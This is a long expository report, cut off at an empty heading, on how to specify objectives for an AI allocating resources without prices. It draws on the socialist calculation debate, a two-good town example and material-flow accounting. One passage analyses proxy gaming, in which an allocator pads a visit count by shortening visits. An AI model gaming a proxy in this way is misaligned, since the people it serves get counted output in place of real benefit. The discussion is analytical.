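# Specifying objectives for an AI that allocates resources without prices

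## The problem and a small example

Resource allocation is the assignment of limited goods, materials and labour to competing uses. Most modern economies leave much of it to money prices. Bakers who want flour, for example, compete for it by paying. But some allocation has always happened without prices. Hospitals divide beds among wards, armies divide fuel among units, and nearly every country forbids the sale of kidneys, so kidneys have to be allocated another way. AI systems can now make such decisions, or draft them for people to sign. This report calls such a system an allocator. It chooses a plan, which is an assignment of resources to uses.

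An allocator needs an inventory of resources and a list of production methods, including what each method uses up and yields. Together these determine the feasible plans, the ones that the available resources and known methods allow. The allocator also needs an objective, a rule for saying which of two feasible plans is better. Engineers and storekeepers can supply the inventory and the methods by observation, but nobody can find the objective that way. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) cited a common definition of economics as the study of the "best use of scarce resources" and noted that each noun and adjective in that phrase needs further definition to fit the decision at hand. For the allocator, "best" is the hardest of these words to define.

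Where every outcome has a price, a rough objective is easy to specify, because plans can be ranked by the value of their outputs minus the value of their inputs. Calculation in kind instead compares plans by their separate physical quantities (tonnes, hours, megawatt-hours, clinic visits), without converting them to money or any other single unit. The Viennese philosopher Otto Neurath championed it, and the economist Ludwig von Mises began his 1920 attack on socialist planning as a reply to him, as Boettke, Candela and Truitt recount in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024).

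### Three jobs that prices do

Prices give people a common unit for adding unlike goods together. A bicycle maker can subtract the cost of steel and wages from the revenue on bicycles because all of these are measured in money. Labour hours or tonnes could also serve as common units, though not necessarily good ones.

Prices also carry information about scarcity. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the classic example. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Other users of tin respond by using less, and they don't need to know which of the two happened.

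Prices also reward people for acting on what they learn, since whoever uses less tin keeps the savings. Makowski and Ostroy's *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism* (1992) treats information and incentive as distinct features of the price system, with different implications for market socialism. In a real market the two are hard to separate. Milton and Rose Friedman argued in *Free to Choose* (1980), in a passage reprinted by Econlib, that prices cannot transmit information and motivate people to use it without also affecting the distribution of income.

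An allocator might get its information and incentives from something other than prices. Software doesn't need to be paid to notice a shortage, though the people who report to it may still need a reason to report truthfully. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot, because it turns local know-how into data that a head office can own and copy, and lets the head office process far more of that data than any human manager could. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customers wanted peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's sales data may now give the executive the advantage.

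Even if they are entirely right, the common unit is still missing, and Hayek explains why more data will not supply it. With all the relevant information, he wrote, the allocation problem becomes one of pure logic, but only if the planner can also "start out from a given system of preferences". Even a single mind with all the data would still need "rates of equivalence" between resources, which cannot be derived from the resources' physical properties alone. *Why a Socialist Economy is "Impossible"* takes this distinction much further. On Salerno's reading of Mises, planners with complete knowledge would still be unable to calculate at all, and no scheme of managerial bonuses would help. Salerno writes as a partisan, and one can accept that calculation, knowledge and incentives are separate problems without accepting his conclusion that a socialist economy is literally impossible.

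*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) describes an allocator for which prices still supply the common unit. McAllester imagines an economy with no human labour in manufacturing or management. Inputs, outputs and natural endowments are all physical rates, as they would be in calculation in kind. The objective is consumption weighted by market prices, which consumers generate by buying things. McAllester compares purchases to votes, concedes that the rich get more of them, and sets the unfairness aside to focus on the mathematics. He also leaves open whether an automated pursuit of this objective would stay aligned as the economy evolves. A common unit therefore doesn't guarantee a good objective, but without consumer prices McAllester's allocator would have no objective, only a description of what the factories can do.

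A more pessimistic view is that losing prices also destroys the evidence needed to rebuild the list. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) separates a planner's computing problem from its input problem, and claims that nobody can elicit true preferences and costs unless people face binding budgets, that is, prices. The paper offers this as an argument, not a theorem, and says that a working method of getting people to reveal their preferences without such constraints would refute it.

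### A town with two goods

Consider a town that makes only food and clinic visits. Each week it has 1,000 labour hours and 900 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. A tonne of food takes 4 hours and 6 MWh. A clinic visit takes 2 hours and 1 MWh. If F is tonnes of food and V is visits, a plan is feasible when neither is negative and

4F + 2V ≤ 1,000 (labour hours)

6F + V ≤ 900 (MWh)

If the town makes no food, it can provide 500 clinic visits, which use all 1,000 hours of labour and leave 400 MWh of electricity unused. Each tonne of food takes 4 hours of labour, so the clinic must give up 2 visits. The tonne also needs 6 MWh, of which 2 come from the lost visits and 4 from the unused electricity. The unused electricity therefore runs out when the town makes 100 tonnes of food and provides 300 visits, and both resources are then fully used.

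Beyond that point, electricity is the bottleneck. Each additional tonne of food still needs 6 MWh, but all of it now has to come from the clinic, which uses 1 MWh per visit and so must cancel 6 visits. This frees 12 hours of labour, of which food production can use only 4. At 150 tonnes, the clinic provides no visits and 400 hours of labour are unused.

| Plan (tonnes, visits) | Hours used | MWh used | Unused |
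|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 500) | 1,000 | 500 | 400 MWh |
| (100, 300) | 1,000 | 900 | nothing |
| (150, 0) | 600 | 900 | 400 hours |

These are the corner plans, and the two straight lines that join them in order make up the frontier. Each extra tonne of food means 2 fewer visits up to 100 tonnes, and 6 fewer visits from 100 to 150 tonnes.

Suppose the allocator proposes 80 tonnes and 300 visits. The plan is feasible, since it takes 920 hours and 780 MWh, but it is wasteful, because the town could have 100 tonnes and the same 300 visits. A plan is dominated when another feasible plan provides more of at least one good and no less of any other. A feasible plan is efficient if no other feasible plan dominates it. *Efficient Allocation of Resources* (Koopmans 1951) uses essentially this definition for an economy with any number of goods. It includes intermediate goods, such as steel or flour,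 which people want only for making something else and which our town does not have. An allocator can rule out every dominated plan using physical data alone, and nobody who wants more of both goods has reason to object.

The physical data can't rank the plans that remain, which make up the whole frontier from all clinic to all food. To choose among them, the objective needs a trade-off rate, which is how much of one good it will give up for one more unit of another. The simplest kind of objective counts each tonne of food as worth a fixed number of clinic visits. At 1 visit per tonne, the best plan is 0 tonnes and 500 visits. At 4 visits per tonne it is 100 tonnes and 300 visits, and at 8 it is 150 tonnes and 0 visits. The town has the same labour and power in all three cases, so whether it ends up with no food or no clinic depends only on the trade-off rate, which can't be derived from labour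 records or electricity readings.

The allocator cannot choose a plan from the frontier's trade-off rates, 2 and 6, alone. Koopmans proved that every efficient plan in his model has a set of prices that goes with it, and that these prices follow from the production methods and the requirement of efficiency, without a market. But different efficient plans can have different prices, so the allocator can't use them until someone has picked a plan. At (100, 300) the prices are not even unique. Producing another tonne there means giving up 6 visits, while giving up a tonne gains only 2, so any rate from 2 to 6 fits. Koopmans notes that infinitely many sets of prices will do at such a kink. "Steering prices" on final goods move his economy from one efficient plan to another. These come from outside the technology, either prescribed by an authority or generated by consumers' preferences.

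Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, describes the same gap in machine learning. A reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and reward, usually receives its reward as a single number, but accounts in kind have no single unit for expressing that number. He asks which is more valuable if a pair of jeans can be converted into 100 eggs. The conversion ratio is a fact about production and doesn't answer that question.

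The town is much too simple. Like Koopmans's model, it lets production run at any fraction of a unit, rules out economies of scale and ignores stocks of equipment. It also gives the allocator perfect information. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) warns that a credible comparison of planning with markets must not give the planner the true state of the economy while the market has to discover it. The town would fail as such a comparison. It only shows that even an allocator that knows everything about production still needs a source for its trade-off rate.

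### Tonnes and visits as stand-ins

Even if everyone agreed on the trade-off rate, the objective could still be wrong. People in the town want to eat well and be healthy, but the accounts record tonnes and visits. A proxy objective is the measurable objective that designers give an allocator in place of everything people care about. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimises it. Samothrakis gives the example of a factory ordered to bake 100 loaves, which has enormous incentives to cut corners on the bread. Planners can respond with a more detailed specification, but he expects that to produce more sophisticated cheating and an overbearing bureaucracy.

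*Crisis without Collapse* describes the mechanism in its simplest form. If the planner's reward rises in proportion to an observable proxy, and part of the true value earns no reward, the planner does best by putting all its effort into the proxy and none into the rest. In the town, suppose the allocator can also choose how long a visit lasts, and a one-hour visit counts the same as a two-hour one. With no food production, the weekly maximum then rises from 500 visits to 900, the most the electricity supply allows, but this count doesn't measure whether anyone is healthier.

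### Delegating the choice

Some systems already allocate resources where money prices are absent or illegal. Food-bank networks distribute donated food, transplant registries match organs to patients, and schedulers ration processor time on shared computers. Koopmans gave two other examples in 1951. One was the routing of empty railway cars, because there was no market price for having a car in one place instead of another. The other was the US Air Force, where Marshall Wood and George Dantzig collected technical data at one centre, calculated a programme from it, and looked to the new electronic computers to make the method practical.

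By 2026, AI agents had made this kind of delegation far easier. In *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language models resource problems in ordinary prose. The models had to work out the variables, objective and constraints, then write, run and repair a solver program. A small open model with 9 billion parameters reached about 93% accuracy on a benchmark of linear-programming problems, the same type as the town's problem. Realistic planning jobs are harder. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contains 107 of them, with data scattered over several files and hidden checks on the result, and the best agent tested passed 35.51%. That was in June, with models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. According to *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger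 and Metzger, 2026), supply-chain agents can now detect a disruption, weigh the options and act within minutes, a process that used to take days. Metzger heads industry AI at the software company SAP.

Tests of this kind fix the objective in advance. Luo and colleagues grade each submission against a reference answer, and Li and colleagues included only tasks with an explicit objective. If we give the same agents the town's hours and megawatt-hours and ask for the best weekly plan, a grader has no reference answer to check the plan against.

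An agent may well return a plan even without a stated objective, because language models already follow some allocation rules by default. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that models identified moral responsibility about as accurately as people do, but systematically did not act on those judgments when allocating scarce medical resources. They followed procedural fairness instead, across model families and medical domains, and extended thinking strengthened this tendency. Many people would defend that rule in a hospital. A town council that left its objective blank might get this rule or another, and would have to infer which from the weekly plans.

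## Whether costs can be compared without a common unit

The town's allocator kept labour hours and megawatt-hours in separate accounts and checked every plan against both. Ludwig von Mises thought that nobody could run a large economy this way. He argued that even a community that knows exactly which goods it wants cannot find out how to make them economically unless it can express all its inputs in one unit.

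### The railway

The central example in Mises's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) is a railway. Should a community build a new line, and if so, along which route? The line would make some goods cheaper to carry. Building and running it would take labour, iron, coal, building materials and machines. With money prices, a planner adds up the savings and subtracts the expenses. Without them, the planner has one list of physical savings, another of physical expenses, and no way to set the first against the second. The reasoning has four steps:

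1. Producers can make most things by more than one method, and the methods use different mixtures of inputs.
2. To find the most economical method, a planner has to compare those mixtures.
3. Nobody can compare them without a common unit.
4. Only a market in which owners buy and sell the means of production can supply that unit.

Under socialism, as Mises defines it, the community owns all the means of production, so nobody trades them and they have no prices. The planners can still order a railway to be built, but they would be guessing whether it is worth the resources it uses.

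Mises thought that calculation in kind fails only for goods that people use to make other goods, and only when the chains of production are long. He conceded that a socialist community could choose among final goods without calculation, since it would know whether it preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil. He expected people to trade their rations, so that cigars would acquire a price in cigarettes. He also thought that a lone farmer could choose between pasture and hunting, and a father could run a household, without accounts.

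Producers clearly have many methods to choose from. In *The Impossibility of Economic Calculation under Socialism*, a chapter of his later book *Human Action* that is online at Econlib, Mises remarks that technology can now make almost anything out of almost everything. He mentions two ways that cities get clean water, which are bringing it from far away by aqueduct and purifying the water nearby. The aqueduct takes more construction, and purification takes more chemicals every year. Neither is better on every count, so someone has to decide how much construction work a tonne of chemicals is worth. Mises also says that only the money cost stops cities from synthesising drinking water in factories. But synthesis would probably take more energy and more equipment than purifying river water, and an engineer can reject a method that needs more of every input without knowing any prices.

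### Neurath's reply

Otto Neurath denied that a rational choice needs a common unit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy*, he opposed both money units and labour units. In the early 1910s he argued that nobody can measure pleasure in fixed units even for one person, let alone add up the pleasures of several. But statisticians can record what he called conditions of life: what people eat in a year, how they are housed, how much they read and work, and how often and how seriously they fall ill. Each possible plan would have a profile of many such figures. People would compare the profiles as wholes and "directly judge the desirability" of each.

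A community that needs more energy, for example, can harness a watercourse or extend a coal mine, a choice Mises lists among the decisions too complicated for rough valuation. Neurath's statisticians would draw up one complete plan with the hydroelectric station and another with the larger mine. The coal plan might show more hours underground, more lung disease and less coal left for later generations. The water plan might show a flooded valley, and fewer new houses while builders work on the dam. The people's representatives would read both plans and pick one, without the effects of either being added up into a single total.

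In Neurath's scheme, experts work out which plans are possible but don't choose among them. Thomas Uebel makes this distinction in his introduction to Neurath's *Economic Writings* (2004), and adds that Neurath left the question of political power open, which Uebel considers deliberate but problematic. Neurath didn't want the experts to fill this gap. *The economic calculation debate*, an online forum thread, quotes a 1942 passage in which he criticises the technocratic movement for believing in "one best solution" with its optimum happiness and optimum working week. He also expected that judgement would sometimes fail to settle a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would then rather toss a coin than rely on a bad metaphysical theory.

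Scholars dispute whether Mises would have disagreed with any of this. The philosopher John O'Neill attributes to him an "algorithmic" conception of practical reason, on which a rational choice is one that a mechanical procedure can settle in a single unit. Greenwood (2006), in *Commensurability and beyond*, thinks this misreads him, and relies on Mises's own example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall. If the works would produce energy worth 12 million, cost 9 million to build and run, and lose the community 1 million in income from tourists, then keeping the waterfall costs the community 12 − 9 − 1 = 2 million. People still have to decide whether the waterfall's beauty is worth that much. On Greenwood's reading, Mises allows for ends that share no unit, and needs the common unit only for means.

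The 1920 essay supports Greenwood's reading. In it, Mises says that beauty, health and honour move rational people just as economic factors do, and that the socialist state and Robinson Crusoe must both choose between material and other satisfactions. O'Neill can cite later remarks, such as one from 1949 that people can compare projects only by using money prices. But Mises is harder to answer on Greenwood's reading, because he already accepts the objection that money can't measure health.

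The sociologist Max Weber, who criticised calculation in kind at about the same time, distinguished between formal and substantive rationality. An economy is formally rational to the extent that people can and do settle its decisions by numerical calculation. It is substantively rational to the extent that it provides for people well by the standard of some chosen value, such as equality. Weber considered money the most formally rational means of calculation, but didn't think that formal rationality guaranteed substantive rationality. Neurath's profiles aim at substantive rationality. They don't help a factory manager find out whether the factory is wasting steel, and Weber, as Greenwood notes, thought calculation in kind could not objectively solve some problems of this kind.

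Neurath's answer on this point is thin. He regarded the valuation of separate inputs as a by-product of money accounting that socialism could do without, and Greenwood faults him for refusing to look for a substitute. Someone still has to draw up the plans that the people's representatives choose from. If an economy makes 1,000 products and each can be made in two ways, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of methods, a number with 302 digits. The representatives can study perhaps a dozen plans. Their judgement may be good enough to choose among those, but they can't use it to find the dozen worth studying among so many combinations.

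### Labour hours as the unit

Suppose the town learns a second way to grow food. The old, powered method takes 4 hours and 6 MWh per tonne. The new method uses more handwork and takes 8 hours and 2 MWh, so neither is better on both counts.

Many socialists before Neurath would have used hours of labour as the common unit. Friedrich Engels expected a socialist society to work out how much labour goes into a steam engine or a harvest and to plan with those figures. Mises agreed that only labour could conceivably serve as an objective unit under socialism, but he raised two objections to using it.

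One of Mises's objections to labour accounting is that it leaves out natural resources, except for the work of extracting them. In his example, products P and Q each take 10 hours of labour, including the labour that goes into a raw material. P uses two units of the raw material and Q uses one. Labour accounting gives them the same cost, although P uses up twice as much of the scarce material.

In the town, the error is large. A planner who counts only hours will always choose the powered method, which takes 4 hours per tonne instead of 8. If the town wants only food, it then gets 150 tonnes, as before. It could have 190 tonnes, 130 from the powered method and 60 from the hand method, which would use up both resources exactly. The planner loses 40 tonnes by treating electricity as free. Some ecological economists would measure costs in energy instead. The planner would then use only the hand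 method, run out of labour at 125 tonnes, and leave 650 MWh unused.

Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, defend labour accounting against Mises but admit that natural resources are a problem for it. They reply that markets have the same problem. When American farming spread westward, they argue, the newest land was the most fertile, so prices gave farmers no reason to conserve soil, and the Dust Bowl followed. That may well be true, but it doesn't improve the labour accounts. They also propose that planners fund research into substitutes for any resource that nature doesn't replace, and charge the research hours to the industries that use the resource.

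If each megawatt-hour carries a charge of 1 labour hour, both methods come to 10 hours a tonne, and the planner has no reason to avoid the hand method. At half an hour per megawatt-hour, the planner would always choose the powered method, and at two hours it never would. So the charge must be exactly right, and nothing ties the size of a research budget to the right figure. Cottrell and Cockshott say that no simple algorithm can set that budget, and that environmental questions may need political judgement, without reduction to a single number. This is sensible, but it means that hours are no longer the common unit.

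Mises's other objection is that an hour of one person's work isn't worth the same as an hour of another's. Wages would give a ratio between them, but wages come from the market that socialism abolishes, so he concluded that planners would have to pick an arbitrary ratio. Cottrell and Cockshott have a better reply to this objection. They treat a skill as a product that takes labour to make and wears out over a career. If it takes 4,000 hours to train a nurse who then works for 40,000, each hour she works includes 0.1 hours of training and counts as 1.1 hours. Some of the training hours were worked by teachers, who are skilled too, so the planners recalculate with the teachers' higher figure and repeat until the results stop changing.

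This procedure gives a definite ratio, so Mises was wrong to say that the ratio must be arbitrary. But the ratio reflects what went into training the nurse, and the allocator needs to know what the town loses if she spends the next hour on something else. If the town has only one nurse this winter and a long queue of patients, an hour of her work may be worth far more than 1.1 hours of anyone else's, however short her training was.

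Cottrell and Cockshott accuse Mises, with some justice, of a double standard. He grants that money has serious defects but says it always suffices for practical life, yet he treats two defects in labour accounting as fatal. A rough unit can be good enough. In the town, counting hours leads to the right method whenever people want 300 clinic visits or more, because labour is then the bottleneck. But no one can tell from the labour accounts alone when this is so.

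### A unit that comes out of the plan

The allocator can choose between the two methods without first having a unit for cost. It fixes the number of clinic visits and searches for the mix of methods that produces the most food.

| Clinic visits required | Tonnes by powered method | Tonnes by hand method | Total tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 300 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 110 | 20 | 130 |
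| 100 | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| 0 | 130 | 60 | 190 |

Cottrell and Cockshott accept Mises's point for local decisions, such as those of farmers who know only their own fields. They agree that anyone who wants to compare two methods by arithmetic has to convert the inputs to a common unit. They deny that the same holds for a search over the whole economy. A butterfly, they say, weighs the energy its wing movements use against the nectar it might reach, using a nervous system that performs no arithmetic.

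The butterfly is an odd example because it has a common unit, energy, which wing movements use and nectar supplies. Cottrell and Cockshott also mention Cockshott's planning method, which was inspired by neural networks and also minimises a single number, the shortfall from a target. The town is a better example of their point because the allocator keeps hours and megawatt-hours in separate accounts throughout the search and maximises only food.

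The search produces a common unit as a by-product. When the town requires 100 visits, one more hour of labour would let it grow another 0.1 tonnes of food, and so would one more megawatt-hour. An hour and a megawatt-hour are therefore worth the same for the moment, and farmers could use that rate in their own decisions much as they would a price. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed how to obtain such values for much larger plans.

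Mises wrote that a socialist administration might be able to value any means of production by working out what people would lose without it. He denied only that it could express these losses in a common unit, as a market does in money. The town's allocator can do this, because the loss of an hour and the loss of a megawatt-hour can both be measured in tonnes of food. An allocator can therefore calculate a common unit for inputs without a market, provided that it knows the production methods and somebody has settled what the town wants.

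Both provisos matter. If the town asks for 400 visits instead of 100, the value of an extra megawatt-hour falls from 0.1 tonnes to nothing, because electricity is no longer scarce, and the value of an hour rises to 0.25 tonnes. These values change even though the data on farms and power stations stay the same. The common unit for comparing resources depends on a decision about goals, and until someone makes that decision, an hour of labour has no value for the allocator to calculate.

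David Ramsay Steele, who otherwise defends Mises, thinks the concession about wine and oil was a blunder for a related reason. In a passage that Greenwood quotes, he objects that people can't say how many goods they want if they don't know what the goods cost to make. He is right that the town council shouldn't demand 400 visits before it knows how much food it will lose, but the table shows that loss. The council can choose ends and means together by reading five rows because there are only two goods. If there were thousands, it would have far too many rows to read and would need some rule for choosing among them.

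### Where the list of methods comes from

Hayek's argument would hold even if the allocator had a good common unit, because it concerns the numbers that went into the search. Someone had to try the hand method to discover that it takes 8 hours and 2 MWh. If the powered method really takes 7 MWh per tonne, the plan for 190 tonnes needs 1,030 MWh. The town has only 900 MWh, so the plan fails whatever unit is used to compare costs.

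Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) explain in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* that, for Hayek and his successors, a planner can't simply collect this kind of knowledge, because it is scattered among people who often can't put it into words, such as a shipper who sees on the spot how to fill a half-empty vessel. It also changes, partly because people look for new methods when prices move. Mises saw the importance of change too. He allowed that an economy in which nothing changed could, at least conceptually, go on without calculation by repeating an arrangement inherited from the market.

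Scholars disagree about whether Mises and Hayek made one argument or two. O'Neill thinks their assumptions conflict. Greenwood, following the economist Don Lavoie, thinks Hayek expanded on what Mises had said. Whoever is right, the two problems need different remedies, because better sensors won't give the allocator a trade-off rate and a better objective won't correct a wrong figure for electricity.

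### What a very capable AI changes

Computers have reopened the dispute. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that advances in computation cannot replace the competitive discovery of markets. They see the hard part as finding the few economically viable production methods among the many that are technically feasible. They think computerised planning models assume that the viable methods are already known.

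Dapprich and Greenwood reply that an optimiser does this sorting. The town example supports this, since the allocator found that an all-food plan needs both food methods without any input saying which was economical. They also cite Cockshott's projection that a supercomputer could calculate a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes. He extrapolated this from small test economies, so the exact figure deserves little trust, but even a much slower machine could recalculate every night as supplies change. If the computer publishes the input values that each plan produces, people on the spot can use them to judge whether a new method is worth trying, as they now use prices.

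Dapprich and Greenwood acknowledge the limits of the model they discuss, which Dapprich built. It plans totals for whole sectors and doesn't tell any particular factory what to do. It can sort only the methods that somebody has already entered, and it gives nobody a motive to look for others. A very capable AI might make up for some of this, since it could plan in finer detail and propose new methods itself. It would still have to try them out, and trials use labour and materials. Which trials are worth the labour again depends on what the town wants.

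In a later exchange, Boettke and Candela objected that planners had not explained how they would discover consumers' changing preferences. Dapprich and Greenwood answered with two feedback loops that Cockshott and Cottrell proposed in 1993. People receive tokens and spend them on goods. If apples sell out, their token price rises, and if they pile up, it falls. Planners then compare the token price with the cost of growing apples, and raise the production target when the price is high relative to that cost. The loops rely on people soon wanting roughly what they wanted recently, though machine-learning forecasts might improve on that assumption.

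This is a real answer to Boettke and Candela, but it gives up calculation in kind for consumer goods, because token prices are a common unit, like the consumer prices in McAllester's automated economy. Someone also has to decide how many tokens each person gets. The loops get no input on goods that people don't buy individually, such as a free clinic or Mises's waterfall.

In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling makes the more basic objection that computation is not economic calculation, because opportunity costs depend on human preferences and a machine has none. She quotes Stephen Phelan, who wrote in 2020 that "Humans tell the AI what to care about", as when they tell it to win at chess. Language models do pick up allocation habits in training, such as the procedural fairness in the medical tests, but the town did not choose those habits.

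Even if a stronger AI could predict without error how each of 1,000 residents would choose between any two rows of the table, it would still have to be told how to weigh their preferences against each other. Suppose 600 prefer 160 tonnes of food and 100 clinic visits, while 400, including most of the sick, prefer 100 tonnes and 300 visits. The allocator could follow the majority, give extra weight to the sick, or settle on 130 tonnes and 200 visits, which is nobody's first choice.

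## Choosing what to measure and in which units

The town's residents could disagree about food and clinic visits because somebody had already decided to measure them in tonnes and visits. An allocator for a whole country would need thousands of such decisions. Statisticians have long made them in physical units, mostly through material-flow accounting, in which they record the weight of what an economy takes in, gives off and keeps.

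### Mass in and mass out

Statisticians first draw a boundary around the economy and count only what crosses it. Eurostat (2026), the EU's statistical office, draws it around a country's resident households and firms, wherever they operate. Diesel that a Spanish haulier buys in France counts as a Spanish import. Eurostat leaves out bulk flows of water and air.

Extraction covers crops, timber, fish, ores, sand, stone and fossil fuels, but only the part that people use. The *SEEA Technical Note* (2017), a guide from the United Nations Statistics Division, excludes the rock that miners dig through to reach an ore and the unwanted fish in a trawler's net. It also excludes farm animals, because statisticians have already counted their fodder.

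Extraction plus imports minus exports gives domestic material consumption, or DMC. For Spain in 2024, INE's *Material Flow Accounts* (2025), from the national statistics institute, has these figures in millions of tonnes:

372.0 extracted + 247.2 imported − 176.6 exported = 442.6

That is 9.1 tonnes per person. Some of this material soon leaves the economy as emissions, dumped waste, fertiliser on fields or rubber worn off tyres. The rest stays in buildings, roads and machines. Since matter doesn't vanish, the mass entering the economy must equal the mass leaving it plus the change in stock.

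When a tonne of carbon burns, it combines with about 2.7 tonnes of oxygen from the air and leaves as 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a power station seems to emit more mass than it takes in. Statisticians therefore add the oxygen to the inputs and the water vapour from combustion to the outputs, and call these entries balancing items. The 2021 figures in Eurostat's *Circular economy* (2023) add up without them, presumably because Eurostat had already subtracted the oxygen from the emissions.

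| EU, 2021 | Billion tonnes |
|---|---|
| Extraction | 5.44 |
| Imports | +1.62 |
| Exports | −0.74 |
| Emissions to air and water | −2.49 |
| Material scattered or worn away in use | −0.25 |
| Waste sent to landfill | −0.64 |
| Net addition to stock | 2.94 |

The EU also recycled or backfilled 1.03 billion tonnes of waste that year. This waste isn't in the table because it never crossed the boundary.

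### Extraction in other countries

Domestic material consumption (DMC) has a serious weakness as a target, because statisticians record a country's own metal mining as crude ore but record imports at the weight of the product. If an ore is 1% copper, a country that mines its own copper records 100 tonnes for every tonne of metal, while a country that imports the metal records 1 tonne. An allocator that had to reduce DMC could close the mine, import the copper and report a saving of 99 tonnes for each tonne of metal, although miners elsewhere would dig up just as much rock. DMC fell while the economy grew in about a third of EU countries between 2000 and 2023, but Eurostat cautions in *Resource productivity statistics* that moving material-intensive production abroad could also explain this.

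The material footprint corrects for this by counting all the raw material extracted anywhere in the world to supply what a country's residents consume and invest. According to the European Environment Agency's *Raw material consumption* (2025), imports made up 27% of the EU's domestic material consumption (DMC) in 2019 but 53% of its material footprint.

The correction makes the figure less certain, because Eurostat has to estimate the ore used to make an imported phone with an economic model. The EEA put the EU's footprint for 2024 at 14.1 tonnes per person, while Oger (2026), in *Setting a material footprint target in the EU Circular Economy Act*, gives 13.7 for the same year. That gap is small, but estimates for single countries can vary far more. Eurostat's *Material flow accounts statistics* (2024) listed the Netherlands as having the lowest footprint in Europe in 2022, at 6.8 tonnes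 per person. In the EEA's ranking for 2024, the Netherlands has the second highest in the EU, after Finland. Dutch consumption can't have changed that much in two years. More likely, the estimates changed, and they must be hard to make for a country that re-exports so much of what it imports. An allocator told to keep the Dutch footprint under 10 tonnes per person would already have met that target on the earlier estimate, but would have needed large cuts to meet it on the later one.

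Imports and exports cancel out for the world as a whole, so the difficulty disappears. The UN Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* puts world extraction at 100 billion tonnes in 2020 and projects 160 billion by 2060 if current trends continue.

### Flows between industries

National material-flow accounts record what enters and leaves an economy, but an allocator also has to know what moves within it, such as how much steel goes from the mills to the builders. The UN's System of Environmental-Economic Accounting, which the UN Statistical Commission adopted as an international standard in 2012, provides physical supply and use tables for recording these flows. One table lists who supplies each natural input, product and waste, and the other lists who uses it. The columns are industries, households, additions to stock, the rest of the world and the environment. For every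 row, total supply must equal total use. UNSD explains that material-flow accounts fill in only the cells at the edges of these tables. The UN system has separate accounts for energy, in joules, and for land.

From a full set of supply and use tables, statisticians can derive a physical input-output table, which shows how much each industry takes from every other industry per unit of output. Planners need this for intermediate goods, which the town doesn't have. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 0.5 tonnes of coal, and a tonne of coal takes 0.02 tonnes of steel for mining equipment. If builders want 100 tonnes of steel, the mills need 50 tonnes of coal. To dig that coal, the mines need another tonne of steel, which takes another half tonne of coal, and so on. If S is total steel and C is total coal,

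S = 100 + 0.02C

C = 0.5S

so the economy must make about 101 tonnes of steel and 50.5 tonnes of coal. Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, tried to do this with "material balances", a tally for each commodity of planned output against planned needs. A change in one tally upset others, which upset others again. The CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* (1980) judged that Gosplan probably followed up only the initial effects. A computer can solve the equations for thousands of goods at once.

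Each row of an input-output table can keep its own unit, such as tonnes of coal or megawatt-hours of electricity, but then nobody can add up a column. If every row is in tonnes, statisticians can add up the columns and check that each industry's inputs weigh as much as its outputs, but the table leaves out anything that has no weight. In the town, it would leave out labour and electricity, the only two things the allocator has to ration.

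### Tonnes, joules and hectares

Adding up tonnes makes the tonne a common unit, so a tonne of sand counts the same as a tonne of mercury, even if the total is meant as a neutral summary of physical data. If the town's allocator maximised the weight of its output, it would grow 150 tonnes of food and close the clinic, because a clinic visit weighs nothing.

Oger wants EU law to set a binding limit on the material footprint, because the existing target covers only the share of materials that come from recycling, and that share could double while total extraction kept rising. A limit in tonnes would rule this out, and Eurostat already collects the data. But sand, gravel, limestone and other non-metallic minerals made up 51% of the EU's footprint in 2024, fossil fuels 16% and metals 10%. The EEA notes that the non-metallic minerals do less environmental and climate damage than metals and fossil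 fuels, because most of them are inert. An allocator that had to cut the total by 10% could do it by using about a fifth less of these minerals, without saving any oil or copper. Oger also proposes separate milestones for construction, transport and food, which would limit this kind of substitution, but the total in tonnes would then no longer be the whole objective.

If planners measure in joules instead of tonnes, gravel counts for almost nothing, and wind and sunlight, which material accounts leave out, become large inputs. Energy accounting treats a joule of heat in warm water the same as a joule of electricity, although only the electricity can run a hospital scanner.

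Exergy is the most work that anyone could get out of something as it comes into balance with its surroundings. For heat at a steady temperature T, with surroundings at T₀ (both in kelvin), the usable fraction is 1 − T₀/T. If the air is at 10°C, the fraction for heat at 60°C is 1 − 283/333, or 0.15, so a kilowatt-hour of electricity counts for almost seven times as much as a kilowatt-hour of that heat. Engineers use exergy to spot waste in a boiler or a factory. As an objective, however, it would value a litre of cooking oil and a litre of diesel nearly equally, because both could do about the same work, and it would give a vaccine about the same value as any other small bottle of mostly water.

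A total in hectares counts a hectare of desert the same as a hectare of river delta. Planners can weight land by its crop yield, but then a peat bog full of rare birds counts for less than a field of sugar beet. They would need separate weights for food and for wildlife, and someone would have to decide how much each matters.

Weights are easier to defend when everything in the total affects the same thing. For example, climate scientists add up greenhouse gases in carbon-dioxide equivalents, weighting each gas by how much it alters the earth's energy balance over a set period, usually 100 years. Physics determines the weights once someone has chosen the period, but that choice still requires deciding how much the near future matters. A tonne of methane counts for about 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years and about 80 over 20 years.

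### What goes in the ledger

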